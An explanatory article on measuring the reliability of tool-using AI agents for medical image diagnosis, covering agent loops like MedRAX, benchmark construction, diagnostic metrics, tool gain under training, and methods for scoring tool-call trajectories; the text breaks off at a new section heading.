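# How reliable are AI agents that use external tools to diagnose from medical images, and how is their reliability measured?

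## What does a medical imaging agent do when it calls a tool?

A medical imaging agent answers questions about X-rays and scans by combining a general-purpose AI model with specialist programs, called tools. The general-purpose model is a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text as input and produces text. One tool might outline the lungs, while another estimates the probability of pneumonia. The VLM requests a tool, receives its output, and then either requests another tool or gives an answer. Much of the research deals with chest X-rays, which make up the largest share of the more than 4.2 billion diagnostic radiology procedures performed each year, according to a United Nations count cited in *MedRAX* (Fallahpour, Ma and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a chest X-ray agent of the same name.

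In a VLM, an image encoder turns the picture into a sequence of features, which are lists of numbers summarising what the image contains. A small adapter network converts those features into the numerical format that the language model uses for pieces of text. The language model then takes the picture and the question as one input and writes its reply piece by piece, with each piece depending on that input and everything written so far. *CWCD* (2026), a paper on generating chest X-ray reports, describes this design.

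This makes a VLM far more flexible than older radiology programs, which each did one rigid job, such as drawing a box around a lesion, and could not take unexpected questions as a VLM can (Albera, Colarieti and colleagues, *Technical architecture for integrating vision-language models with DICOM viewers*, 2026). But the process above does not include taking measurements, and some diagnoses depend on them. Doctors judge whether a heart is enlarged partly by the cardiothoracic ratio, the width of the heart divided by the width of the chest. In an example from *CXReasonAgent* (2026), MedGemma, Google's medical VLM, put the ratio at about 0.6 and concluded that the heart was enlarged. An agent with measuring tools got 0.42 for the same X-ray, which is normal. This is one hand-picked case, but it shows why people want to give VLMs measuring tools.

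### The loop

The usual design comes from *ReAct* (2022), which lets a language model write a thought in free text between actions. The thought changes nothing in the outside world, but it stays in the model's input and so affects what the model does next.

MedRAX runs this loop around a VLM, which was GPT-4o in the original tests. On each pass, the VLM receives the question, the images and the record so far, and writes out its reasoning. If it needs something from the user, it asks for it, and if it has enough information to answer, it does so and the loop ends. Otherwise it issues a tool call. This is a short structured request that names a tool and its arguments, such as the path to an image file. The harness, which is the software around the model, runs the tool and adds the reasoning, the call and the result to the record for the next pass. The full record of one case is its trajectory.

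The harness sets the rule for when the agent stops, and this rule varies between studies. The published MedRAX algorithm has a time limit. *EATS* (Li, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reran the agent with newer models and capped it at seven steps, while *MEISSA* (Chen, Bai and colleagues, 2026) allowed four steps for a similar set of tools. The prompt also matters. *EATS* describes one that instructs the model to rely on its own view of the image, treat tools as complementary evidence and assess their outputs critically. Two tests of nominally the same agent can therefore differ in ways unrelated to the VLM or the tools.

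MedRAX's tools are mostly neural networks that other groups had already trained:

| Tool | What runs underneath | Takes in | Returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | DenseNet-121 from the TorchXRayVision library | An image | Probabilities for 18 findings |
| Report generator | SwinV2 image network with a BERT text decoder | An image | Written findings and a summary impression |
| Segmenter | PSPNet (MedSAM is also available) | An image and a list of organs | Outlines of the organs, with measurements |
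| Phrase grounder | Maira-2 | An image and a phrase | Coordinates of a box around the finding |
| Chest X-ray expert | CheXagent | One or more images and a prompt | Free text |
| General medical question answering | LLaVA-Med | A question, with or without an image | Free text |
| X-ray generator | RoentGen | A text description | A synthetic X-ray |
| Utilities | Ordinary software | Image files and data | Converted files, plots, displayed images |

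The published tests used the first six tools. Adding another requires only a short description of its inputs, outputs and purpose, with no retraining of the VLM. The VLM's information about a tool therefore comes mainly from this description. Li and colleagues reproduce the descriptions, some of which include warnings that LLaVA-Med may be less reliable for detailed chest X-ray work and that the segmenter's area estimates are inaccurate unless the image is in DICOM, the standard medical file format.

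### One X-ray, step by step

Fallahpour and colleagues illustrate the loop with a user who uploads a chest X-ray and asks the agent to locate the main disease. The agent writes that it must first identify the disease, and calls the classifier with the path to the image. The classifier returns its list of probabilities, the highest of which are 95% for effusion (fluid around the lung) and 86% for atelectasis (collapse of part of the lung).

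The agent picks effusion as the most probable finding and calls the phrase grounder with the phrase "pleural effusion". The grounder returns a box with the coordinates 0.1, 0.7, 0.5, 0.9, in fractions of the image's width and height. The box is low on the left of the picture, which is the patient's right, because radiologists view a chest X-ray as though facing the patient. The agent calls the image visualiser to draw the box and answers that the X-ray shows clear signs of pleural effusion. When the user then asks for an outline of the more affected lung, the agent infers from the box that this is the right lung and calls the segmenter with "right lung" as the argument.

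The trajectory is orderly, but all of it depends on the classifier's 95%. The phrase used in the grounding call already named the disease, so the box is weak support for the diagnosis at best. The agent does not pursue the atelectasis, at 86%, after the first step. None of this matters if the classifier was right, but if it was wrong, the later steps would have added a drawing and an outline to a mistaken diagnosis.

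In practice, an agent may call the same tool more than once for one question. With Qwen3-VL 32B, an open-weight VLM, as the core model, Li and colleagues counted an average of 2.54 classifier calls and 2.06 report-generator calls per question. Both tools take only an image as input and return the same output for the same image, so repeating a call on that image adds no information. Some questions include several images, which may explain part of the repetition. The agent took an average of 64 seconds per question.

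### Exact tools and fallible tools

Unlike a calculator, a neural network that classifies X-rays is right for some patients and wrong for others, and its output looks the same either way. Li and colleagues see this as the central difficulty of tool choice in medicine. They argue that how well a neural tool works depends on the case, so an agent can't rely on a fixed description to decide when to use it.

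Many medical tools combine exact calculation with a neural network's output. *CARE-X* (2026), a Microsoft paper on radiology VLMs, includes a chain of three tools for the cardiothoracic ratio. Two measure the widths of the heart and the chest, and the last divides the heart's width by the chest's and compares the result with a threshold of 0.50 for an X-ray taken from back to front or 0.55 for one taken from front to back. The division is exact, but the widths come from outlines drawn by a segmentation network. Suppose a back-to-front X-ray shows a heart 14.0 cm wide and a chest 29.0 cm wide, a normal ratio of 0.48. If the network draws the heart 0.8 cm too wide, the ratio becomes 0.51 and the tool reports an enlarged heart.

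One defence is to check the input before computing measurements. *X-Ragent* (2026) describes an agent whose software withholds the measurements when the outlines are missing or fail a quality check, or when the X-ray is not a back-to-front view. The agent must then treat the withheld measurements as missing evidence, not as a normal finding. This catches visibly bad outlines, but will presumably miss plausible ones that are slightly off.

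When tools make mistakes, it is also harder to tell whether the agent or a tool is responsible for a right or wrong answer. In one of MedRAX's published cases, the agent had to identify a tube on an X-ray. LLaVA-Med, one of its tools, identified the wrong kind of tube, but other tools indicated a chest tube, and the agent correctly answered chest tube. An agent can also answer incorrectly when one of its tools is right, and Fallahpour and colleagues report that MedRAX sometimes struggles when its classifier and segmenter contradict each other on subtle patterns.

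Agreement between the tools is also limited evidence that they are right, because tools that share training data may share mistakes. The classifier and the phrase grounder were both trained on MIMIC-CXR and PadChest, and the classifier and the report generator were both trained on versions of CheXpert. Three matching outputs can therefore be weaker evidence than three independent opinions.

### How ChestAgentBench was built

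To test MedRAX, Fallahpour and colleagues made ChestAgentBench, a set of 2,500 six-option multiple-choice questions based on 675 chest cases from Eurorad, a peer-reviewed collection of radiology case reports. For each case, GPT-4o wrote five questions of different types, including one on the spatial arrangement of findings and one on clinical decisions. That would make 3,375 questions, but the team removed those with ungrounded answers or missing information, leaving 2,500.

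The script that generated the questions is public on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and code, as *Medical X-ray Question Generation Benchmark aka ChestAgentBench*. It gave GPT-4o the patient's history, the written findings, the discussion, the diagnosis and the figure captions, but not the images. It instructed GPT-4o to write questions complex enough to require tools, with wrong options very close to the right one, and not to reveal what the X-ray showed. Because GPT-4o worked from text alone, some questions may depend on details that are hard to see in the published image, and others may be partly answerable from the history.

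Questions about the same patient are also not independent, because an agent that misreads the X-ray is likely to get more than one of them wrong. For a score of 63%, the 95% margin of error would be about 1.9 percentage points if all 2,500 questions were independent, and about 3.6 points if the agent always got a patient's questions all right or all wrong. The actual margin is somewhere between the two, so a difference of a point or two between agents may be due to chance.

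The score is final-answer accuracy, which a program computes by extracting each chosen letter and comparing it with the answer key. MedRAX with GPT-4o reached 63.1% in 2025, compared with 56.4% for GPT-4o without tools. In Li and colleagues' tests, the same loop and tools with GPT-5.5 reached 83.1%, so the older figure understates what such an agent can do now.

### Accuracy, balanced accuracy and F1

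Accuracy is the share of cases a system gets right. It works well enough for six-option questions, where guessing gets about 17% right, but it is misleading when the question is whether a patient has a rare disease.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 X-rays, 30 show the disease. One system answers "no" for every X-ray. Another correctly flags 24 of the 30 but also flags 97 of the 970 that don't show the disease.

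| | Always answers "no" | Looks for the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Sick patients found | 0 of 30 | 24 of 30 |
| Healthy patients cleared | 970 of 970 | 873 of 970 |
| Accuracy | 97.0% | 89.7% |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 85% |
| F1 | 0 | 0.32 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity (the share of sick patients found) and specificity (the share of healthy patients cleared). The useful system scores 85%, the average of 80% and 90%. A system that always gives the same answer scores 50%, however rare the disease.

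F1 combines sensitivity with precision, the share of alarms that are correct. It equals twice the true alarms divided by the sum of twice the true alarms, the false alarms and the missed patients. Here that is 48 / (48 + 97 + 6), or 0.32, which is low because four out of five alarms are false. F1 also depends on how common the disease is. If half of the 1,000 patients were sick, the same sensitivity and specificity would give an F1 of 0.84, while balanced accuracy would stay at 85%. An F1 score from a test set with many sick patients therefore overstates what the same system would achieve on a ward with few.

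Accuracy can be misleading when a disease is rare. Microsoft's *Introducing CARE-X* reports tests on 1,047 hospital X-rays with five conditions, each present in 2.6% to 5.2% of the images. For pneumoperitoneum (free air in the abdomen), MedGemma missed every case, with a sensitivity of 0.00 and a specificity of 1.00. Its accuracy would still be roughly 95% to 97%, because so few of the images showed the condition. Microsoft's own CARE-X model found 89% of the cases with a specificity of 0.94, but its accuracy would be lower than MedGemma's.

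When an agent is tested on many findings at once, its F1 score also depends on how the results are averaged. Micro-averaged F1 pools all the decisions, so common findings dominate. Macro-averaged F1 is the mean of the scores for each finding, with equal weight given to rare and common ones. When Li and colleagues had the MedRAX agent with Qwen3-VL 32B write reports, its micro-averaged F1 over 14 labels was 76.6% and its macro-averaged F1 was 32.8%.

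### The answer, the steps, and how steady they are

All these scores measure the answer. Evaluators can also grade the steps, for instance by comparing an agent's tool calls with a sequence that experts have approved. They can also rerun a case, under the same or different conditions, to see whether the answer and the steps stay the same. *Agentic AI in medicine* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2026), a review of 557 studies, found that most work emphasises measures such as accuracy and F1, and that researchers assess tool selection and reliable execution less consistently.

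Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure how consistent an agent's outcomes and steps are across repeated runs of the same task. They score the consistency of outcomes as (2p − 1)², where p is the agent's success rate on the task. An agent that succeeds in four runs out of five scores 0.36. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, so the score means little without the agent's accuracy. To score the consistency of steps, they compare pairs of runs by how often each action occurs and in what order. They applied their full set of measures to 15 models on two benchmarks of general, non-medical agent tasks and found that reliability had improved only slightly while accuracy rose.

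They measure robustness as accuracy under changed conditions divided by accuracy under the original ones, capped at 1. The changes include rewording the request, renaming a tool's parameters, and making tools time out or return errors. These tests cover only some of the ways an imaging agent's tools can fail. The agent can detect a timeout, but a segmenter that draws the heart 0.8 cm too wide returns a normal-looking result with no error message.

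## Do tools make the diagnosis more accurate?

Tools have made some VLMs better at answering medical questions and others much worse. The standard test is to give a model the same questions with and without tools. The tool gain is the model's accuracy with tools minus its accuracy without them.

The gain in accuracy from tools equals the share of cases that go from wrong to right minus the share that go from right to wrong. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 cases correctly on its own. With tools, it corrects 12 of its 40 mistakes but changes 8 of its 60 correct answers to wrong ones. Its accuracy rises to 64%, a gain of 4 points. A tool that corrected four mistakes and introduced none would produce the same gain without leaving any patient worse off.

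In *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) split both shares again by whether the model called a tool. An answer can change even without a call, because the tool descriptions are in the prompt. Some answers would also change between two runs without tools, because most models choose their words partly at random.

Tool calls can make a weaker model more accurate and a better one less accurate, because the better model has fewer mistakes to correct and more correct answers to spoil. The share of cases corrected by tool calls is the share the model gets wrong alone, times how often it calls a tool in those cases, times how often it then gets the answer right. The share spoiled is calculated the same way, starting from the cases the model gets right alone. Suppose a model is wrong in 40% of cases, calls a tool half the time, and when it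 does, corrects 30% of its mistakes and spoils 10% of its correct answers. Tool calls then correct 6% of all cases and spoil 3%, so accuracy rises by 3 percentage points. If a better model is wrong in only 20% of cases and everything else stays the same, tool calls correct 3% and spoil 4%, so accuracy falls by 1 point.

### Three models on ChestAgentBench

Li and colleagues list ChestAgentBench scores for three models, both alone and in the MedRAX agent. The GPT-4o scores come from the original MedRAX paper. Li and colleagues ran MedRAX with the other two models themselves to get those scores.

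| Core model | Alone | In MedRAX | Tool gain | Tool gain on diagnosis questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.4% | 63.1% | +6.7 | +9.9 |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 63.1% | 64.0% | +0.9 | +1.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 82.4% | 83.1% | +0.7 | +0.3 |

The gain shrinks as the models get better, but this can't be only because better models have fewer mistakes to correct. GPT-4o's net gain equaled about 15% of its mistakes. At the same rate, Qwen3-VL 32B would have gained 5.7 points and GPT-5.5 would have gained 2.7.

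The quality of the tools may be part of the explanation. Two of the six, CheXagent and LLaVA-Med, score only 39.5% and 28.7% on this test when used alone, so they are wrong far more often than GPT-5.5. They might still help with a particular finding, but the agent has to identify which of their answers to ignore.

Three models are too few to establish a trend, especially when they differ in maker and training as well as accuracy, and two research groups ran the agents. The last two gains are small enough that they could be due to chance. For GPT-5.5, the gain is about 18 extra correct answers out of 2,500. If the tools corrected 134 answers and spoiled 116, the 95% margin of error would be about 1.2 points either way, and the true gain could be zero. If they corrected 34 and spoiled 16, the margin would be about 0.6 points, which is smaller than the gain. Both scenarios produce the same overall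 scores, so those scores alone don't show which margin applies.

The average can also hide losses on some types of question. With tools, Qwen3-VL 32B gained 5.0 points on questions about the characteristics of a finding, but lost 1.9 on comparisons and 2.1 on relationships between findings.

A set of tools can offer more than a small gain in accuracy. When Li and colleagues gave the GPT-5.5 agent a memory of earlier tool use, its accuracy reached 85.7%, 3.3 points above GPT-5.5 alone. In *EGSE*, Li, Jia and colleagues (2026) gave an agent running on Qwen3.7-Flash written workflows drawn from earlier cases. Its accuracy rose from 73.75% to 77.70%, while its tool calls fell from 5.8 to 2.3 per case. Both results suggest that the original agents were not making the best use of their tools.

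Training a model to use tools can produce much larger improvements. *X-Ragent* reports that a trained Qwen3-VL-8B with tools scored 14.6 to 18.3 points higher than an untrained one without tools on every ChestAgentBench question type. The training did not include this test. The increase can't be attributed to the tools alone, because the training may also have improved the model's own reading of X-rays.

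### Giving tools to an untrained model

*MIRA* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) separates these effects better than most studies. The researchers started with Qwen3-VL-8B and gave it six tools: zoom, rotate, draw a box, mark points, measure, and search the web. Unlike most of MedRAX's tools, the five image tools contain no medical neural network. To put a box around a lesion, for example, the model has to supply the coordinates, and the tool draws the box there.

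These tools can help the model examine an image, but they don't identify what is in it. In one example, the trained model was uncertain whether a CT scan showed calcium in the wall of the aorta, the body's main artery. It zoomed in, found a bright spot and answered yes. In another, it counted the ribs on a chest X-ray by marking 12 points on each side, and concluded that there were 12 ribs on each side. The tool drew the points but did not check whether each was on a rib.

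Wang and colleagues tested the model on nine sets of medical questions before and after training. All figures are percentages, and the average gives each set equal weight.

| Test | Untrained, no tools | Untrained, tools | Trained, no tools | Trained, tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLAKE | 69.87 | 63.94 | 74.98 | 77.46 |
| PMC-VQA | 54.55 | 43.05 | 53.00 | 58.35 |
| OmniMedVQA | 78.45 | 68.39 | 79.34 | 81.65 |
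| MedLesionVQA | 60.51 | 63.89 | 72.75 | 75.04 |
| MedLesionMCQ | 58.68 | 65.40 | 71.74 | 73.12 |
| VQA-RAD | 61.86 | 54.99 | 62.75 | 68.51 |
| PathVQA | 43.19 | 40.20 | 46.58 | 48.83 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 24.90 | 24.30 | 25.00 | 30.60 |
| MMMU-Medical | 63.60 | 53.20 | 66.00 | 68.93 |
| Average | 57.29 | 53.04 | 61.35 | 64.73 |

Before training, tools lowered the model's average score by 4.25 points. The model did worse on seven tests but better on the two about lesions. Part of the drop could come from scoring. Some tests include open questions that require an exact match, and a model that has just used a tool may word its answer differently. But the largest drop, 11.5 points, was on PMC-VQA, which is multiple choice.

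### How MIRA learned to use its tools

In the first of two training stages, the model learned from worked examples. Existing medical question sets contain images, questions and answers but no tool calls, so Wang and colleagues had stronger models produce the missing steps. Seed 1.8 tried each question first, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and then GPT-5.2 tried the ones it failed.

They used Monte Carlo tree search, a method that explores many possible sequences of steps and spends more time on the promising ones. At each point, the stronger model proposed three next steps. The software ran any tool calls, and another model checked that each box or point was in a sensible place. This checker also knew the correct answer and rated how likely the step was to lead there. The search then chose where to continue by the score

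Q + 1.4 × √(ln(N_parent + 1) / N),

where Q is the average rating of a branch so far, N is the number of times the search has visited it, and N_parent is the number of visits to the step before it. The second term is large for branches with few visits, so the search doesn't settle too early on one line of reasoning.

Successful searches became examples to imitate. A stronger model also helped correct some of the failed searches. It identified the weak evidence and proposed a better next step, the software carried out that step, and the stronger model wrote a corrected ending based on the real result. It also rewrote unclear reasoning in the successful examples so that each tool call had a stated purpose. The final collection had 24,126 examples, including 2,192 corrections.

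The second stage was reinforcement learning. The model made four attempts at each question, and the training made it more likely to repeat the better ones. Each attempt earned a reward of

A × (1 + 0.5 × C) + 0.5 × F.

A is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. C runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well the evidence supports the answer. F is 1 if the format is right. A correct, well-supported and properly formatted answer scores 2, while a wrong answer can score at most 0.5, however well the evidence supports it.

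The prompt also contained a short list of general rules, which another model revised after repeated failures. A revision stayed only if it raised the average reward on a separate set of questions. This criterion is weak, since one accepted revision raised the average only from 1.3813 to 1.3844, which could easily be chance.

Wang and colleagues tested the model after adding each part of the training:

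| Training | Average over nine tests |
|---|---|
| None, with tools | 53.04 |
| Ordinary questions and answers, without tools | 57.50 |
| Successful tool-use examples | 60.01 |
| + corrections of failed attempts | 60.53 |
| + clearer reasons for each tool call | 62.12 |
| + reinforcement learning for correct answers and format | 62.58 |
| + reward for supporting evidence | 62.69 |
| + rules learned from failures | 64.73 |

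Training on successful examples raised accuracy the most, by almost 7 points over no training. Rewarding supported answers added only 0.11 points, though it might improve the reasoning without changing many answers. The rules added 2.04 points, which is surprising given how little the one published revision did by itself.

### The run with tools switched off

With its tools switched off, the trained model averaged 61.35%, 4.06 points more than the original. More than half of its 7.44-point improvement over the original thus remained without any tool calls. The other 3.38 points are the trained model's tool gain, which was positive on all nine tests. The gain may be slightly overestimated, because a model that has learned to work with tools could be at a disadvantage without them.

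Ma and colleagues found a similar pattern outside medicine. They trained two Qwen models to crop and zoom, and throughout training they tested the models on six sets of general images, with and without the tool. Most of the improvement came from the models getting better without the tool. Training changed the tool's effect mainly by making it less harmful, and did little to help the models use it to correct mistakes they would otherwise have made.

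Ma and colleagues' method can also divide MIRA's improvement into two parts. With tools available both before and after training, MIRA's average rose by 11.69 points. Better answers without tools account for 4.06 of those points. The other 7.63 come from the change in tool gain, which was −4.25 before training and +3.38 after. Tools therefore account for a larger share of the improvement than in Ma and colleagues' own experiments, but 4.25 of the 7.63 points only made up for the loss that tools caused before training.

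Most of the improvement on the lesion tests did not depend on the tools. Without tools, the trained model scored 12.2 and 13.1 points higher than the original. Turning on the tools added another 2.3 and 1.4 points. Even ordinary training on questions and answers raised the MedLesionVQA score by 9.7 points. Nearly half of the worked examples came from the team's own image collection, which may have taught the model to recognise lesions directly.

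A better base model can still matter more than tools. Without tools, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 70.54% on the nine tests, almost 6 points above the trained MIRA, and much newer models now exist.

### Needed, optional, unnecessary or harmful

Wang and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to judge whether the tools were worth using. It sorted each case in which the model had called a tool into one of four categories:

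| GPT-4o's judgement | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Needed | 42.6% | 57.8% |
| Optional | 13.6% | 16.0% |
| Unnecessary | 34.8% | 24.6% |
| Harmful | 8.9% | 1.6% |

The model also became more selective. During reinforcement learning, it went from about 2.2 rounds of tool use per case to 1.3.

These judgements fit the rise in accuracy but don't fully explain it. On OmniMedVQA, tools lowered the untrained model's accuracy by 10.1 points, yet GPT-4o judged only 6.5% of its tool-using cases harmful. Even if the model used tools on every question and every harmful case turned a right answer into a wrong one, those cases would explain only 6.5 points of the drop. The rest must come from harm that GPT-4o missed or from cases without a tool call, where the longer prompt might have confused the model, for instance.

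### A second test of training

In *MEDVISTAGYM*, Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026) also found that models not trained to use tools did worse with them. MedVistaGym is a training environment with 15 tools, including zoom, segmentation and searches of medical databases. Access to these tools lowered InternVL3-8B's average score across six tests from 54.66% to 38.88%, and Qwen3-VL-8B's from 55.08% to 43.98%. After training on examples and then reinforcement learning, InternVL3-8B reached 63.09%.

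The training resembled MIRA's, but a correct answer earned extra reward if the model had called a tool, whether or not it needed one. This encourages the model to use tools but doesn't teach it when not to use them.

The average also makes the improvement look broader than it was:

| Test | InternVL3-8B, no tools | After training, with tools | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLAKE | 43.06% | 81.36% | +38.30 |
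| VQA-RAD | 72.91% | 70.75% | −2.16 |
| PathVQA | 68.10% | 69.00% | +0.90 |
| PMC-VQA | 56.50% | 58.00% | +1.50 |
| MMMU (health and medicine) | 55.89% | 56.43% | +0.54 |
| MicroVQA | 31.50% | 43.00% | +11.50 |

About three quarters of the total improvement comes from SLAKE, one of the three tests whose training questions were used to train the model. Without SLAKE, the average rises by only 2.5 points. The starting score on SLAKE is also oddly low. Wang and colleagues measured 73.02% for the same untrained model, so differences in the prompt, the choice of questions or the scoring may explain some of the 38-point gain.

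The result on MicroVQA is more encouraging, because the training did not include that benchmark. But a version trained by reinforcement learning without tools also scored 43.00% on it, so the tools may not explain the result.

How a model gets its tools can also affect its accuracy. GPT-5 scored 67.15% alone, 64.08% with direct access to tools and 71.62% inside MedVistaGym, all without extra training. Nearly all of the improvement over GPT-5 alone came from SLAKE, VQA-RAD and PathVQA. On the other three tests, its average went from 66.89% to 66.91%.

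### When a tool is likely to help

A tool helps most when the answer depends on a detail the model can't make out by itself. This may be why the untrained Qwen3-VL-8B gained on the lesion tests, where a closer look at a small area could answer the question. It lost 10.4 points on MMMU-Medical, which tests expert knowledge as well as perception, and magnifying an image doesn't supply that knowledge. Neither study tested this explanation directly.

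A tool also helps only if the agent applies it to the right part of the image, for example by zooming in on the relevant area or placing the endpoints of a measurement correctly. This is harder in the software radiologists use for full scans, where the agent has to choose among several image series, find the right slice and keep track of which images it has aligned. Current VLMs can operate such software, but giving them more advanced functions doesn't reliably improve their answers. They tend to do better with an automatic segmenter that needs few inputs than with a procedure of several linked steps.

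The two conditions can conflict. A model that can't detect a small lesion may need another clue, such as a symptom or a suspicious area nearby, to choose where to zoom. A detector that searches the whole image removes that need, but the agent must then assess whether the detector's findings are correct.

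## How can a sequence of tool calls be scored?

Evaluators can score an agent's tool calls by comparing them with an expert-approved sequence, called a reference trajectory. They can also test the agent on one step at a time, run a program that checks the end state, or have a language model grade the record of the run. The same run can score anything from 0% to 100%, depending on the method.

In an invented case, a patient's new chest CT shows a nodule, a small round spot in the lung, and the agent is asked whether it has grown since last year. The reference sequence has four calls: segment the nodule, measure it, fetch the 2025 scan, and compare the two scans. The agent segments and measures the nodule correctly but fetches a scan from 2022. It skips the comparison and answers that the nodule has grown, which happens to be right.

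### Comparing the calls with a reference

A common approach is to apply precision, recall (another name for sensitivity) and F1 to tool calls instead of diagnoses. Suppose the agent makes A calls, the reference has R calls, and M of them match, with each call counting at most once. Then

Precision = M / A

Recall = M / R

F1 = 2M / (A + R)

Precision falls when the agent makes unnecessary calls, and recall falls when it leaves out necessary ones. Both scores depend on what counts as a match between the agent's call and a reference call. *AuditKIT* (2026), which describes software for evaluating agents, offers three main rules. The loosest requires only the same tool name. A stricter rule also requires every argument in the reference call but allows extra ones, and the strictest requires identical arguments.

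Evaluators can also score the arguments separately:

Argument accuracy = calls with the right tool and the right arguments / calls with the right tool

Strict whole-sequence match is 1 if the agent makes the same calls as the reference in the same order, and 0 otherwise. A long run with one mistake therefore scores 0, the same as a run that gets every call wrong.

Partial and strict scoring can give very different results. *TRAJECT-Bench* (He, Dai and colleagues, 2025) tested models on everyday tasks such as travel and finance, with more than 1,000 tools in total. When the user only hinted at what they wanted, Claude 3.7 chose 55.4% of the required tools on average, but exactly the right set for only 13.5% of questions. This version of exact match did not check the arguments passed to the tools.

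An agent can also answer correctly with tools that don't match the reference. On the same questions, GPT-5 mini matched the reference tools on 15.5% but answered 38.0% correctly, so it must have answered at least 22.5% of the questions correctly with a different set of tools.

Edit distance is a compromise between these extremes. It is the minimum number of calls that must be added, removed or replaced to turn the agent's sequence into the reference. It is fairer than checking each position separately, because a single extra call at the start makes every later call one position late. An agent that makes this mistake and then follows the reference perfectly could score zero on position-by-position matching, but its edit distance is only 1.

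Reference comparison detects missing, unnecessary and incorrect calls, and it takes few resources to run once the references exist. But it can't show whether the agent used the results. An agent could make all four calls in the nodule case, ignore what they returned and guess.

### Testing one step at a time

An evaluator can instead give the model the first few reference steps, with their outputs, and prompt it for the next step. Ashraf, Jeong and colleagues (2026) include this method in *MedCTA*, a test of medical agents. In the nodule case, the evaluator would give the model four separate prompts. The last would include the correct 2025 scan, even if the model had chosen the 2022 scan a step earlier.

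This shows which decisions are difficult in themselves, because an early mistake can't affect the later steps. *AgroTools* (2026), which tests agricultural agents, also reports how often the model answers when it should call another tool. Skipping the comparison in the nodule case would count as this kind of error.

With this method, the model never has to deal with its own mistakes, so a high score doesn't show that it would notice a bad scan or recover from a failed call. The method also penalises a sensible next step that differs from the reference, such as fetching the old scan before measuring the nodule.

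### Checking the end state

A program can check what the agent has produced, such as the slice on display, the outline of a lesion or the text of an answer. It applies the same rule every time and accepts a correct result however the agent reached it. But this means that lucky guesses and unsafe shortcuts can also pass. In the nodule case, a program that checks only the answer would give the agent full marks.

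A program can catch more mistakes if it checks more of the end state. For example, the agent would fail if the program also required the 2025 scan to be open. *MedOpenClaw and MedFlowBench* (2026) takes this approach with agents that operate medical imaging software, and its tasks can require structured evidence as well as a diagnosis. A program still can't catch a mistake that doesn't affect anything it checks.

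### Asking a language model to judge

A language model can grade a trajectory without an exact reference. Evaluators usually give this LLM judge a list of criteria, called a rubric. The rubric in *Agent Seer* (2026) covers whether a tool was necessary, whether the agent chose the right one, whether the order made sense and whether the arguments were correct. The judge rates each part from 0 to 10.

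Unlike a fixed reference, a judge can accept a reasonable sequence of tool calls that wasn't expected. But it can also miss errors or report ones that aren't there, and its accuracy depends heavily on what it is shown. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) tested this with a simulated customer-support desk by inserting one mistake into each correct run, such as issuing a refund without checking whether the customer was eligible.

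Four of the six types of mistake left the final reply unchanged. Qwen2.5 14B, judging only the request and the reply, did not distinguish runs with these mistakes from correct ones. It flagged 34% to 76% of the runs with mistakes, depending on the type, and flagged the correct versions of the same runs just as often.

When the same model was given the full record and told to check each step, it flagged all 200 of these mistakes and none of the 100 correct runs, but it caught only 9 of 50 invented promises in the reply. A smaller judge, Llama 3.1 8B, flagged every correct run. Both are small, older models, so the exact figures are a poor guide to current judges, but the experiment shows why a judge's detection rate can't be interpreted without its false-alarm rate.

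Fixed rules and AI judges can also err in opposite directions. *AgentRewardBench* (2025) compared both with expert ratings of agents on web tasks. The rules underestimated how often agents succeeded, while a GPT-4o judge overestimated it for nearly every agent. Agreement with clinicians on medical cases needs to be tested separately.

### Every score for the nodule case

The next-step scores in this table assume the agent makes the same choices as in the full run. The LLM judge answers four yes-or-no questions: whether every call was useful, whether the order made sense, whether the arguments were right, and whether the agent gathered enough evidence. It answers yes to the first two.

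| Score | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Precision, tool names only | 3 / 3 | 100% |
| Recall, tool names only | 3 / 4 | 75% |
| F1, tool names only | 6 / 7 | 86% |
| Precision, with arguments | 2 / 3 | 67% |
| Recall, with arguments | 2 / 4 | 50% |
| F1, with arguments | 4 / 7 | 57% |
| Argument accuracy | 2 / 3 | 67% |
| Strict whole-sequence match | One wrong call, one missing | 0% |
| Next step, tool name | 3 / 4 | 75% |
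| Next step, tool name and arguments | 2 / 4 | 50% |
| End state, answer only | Correct answer | 100% |
| End state, answer and 2025 scan open | Wrong scan open | 0% |
| LLM judge | 2 / 4 | 50% |

This run would get perfect scores for tool precision and final-answer accuracy, even though the agent never looked at the scan it needed.

### How errors add up

Small error rates matter more in longer sequences. If an agent gets each step right 90% of the time and its errors are independent, its chance of getting every step right is about 66% for four steps (0.9⁴) and about 5% for 28 steps.

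In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) calculate how many steps a task can have before the chance of completing it without an error drops to one half. This length is ln(0.5) / ln(p), where p is the accuracy per step. It is about 7 steps at 90% accuracy and about 69 at 99%. The formula assumes that each step is equally reliable, that errors are independent and that the agent never corrects itself.

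Errors in medical imaging are often correlated. A faint nodule on a blurry scan is hard to segment and measure, so both steps tend to fail for the same patient. One mistake can also cause another, as when a bad outline leads to a wrong measurement.

Language models can also become less accurate when their input contains their own earlier mistakes. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words, each with a number, and had them keep a running total as new words arrived. The more errors the researchers planted in the record of earlier turns, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Models that reasoned at length before answering did not show this effect.

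When mistakes cluster in this way, more runs are flawless, but the others contain more mistakes. If each of four steps is correct 90% of the time, a run has 0.4 mistakes on average, however they are distributed. Independent errors would affect 34% of runs, with about 1.2 mistakes in each. If errors affected only 20% of runs, those runs would average two mistakes each. The share of flawless runs can range from 60% to 90%, depending on how the errors overlap. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, describes independent errors as a useful baseline but finds that real runs tend either to go well or to fail completely.

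The share of runs without errors also differs from final-answer accuracy, because an agent can recover from a failed call by repeating it, or reach the right answer despite a mistake. It can also complete every step correctly and then misread the result.

### More than one valid sequence

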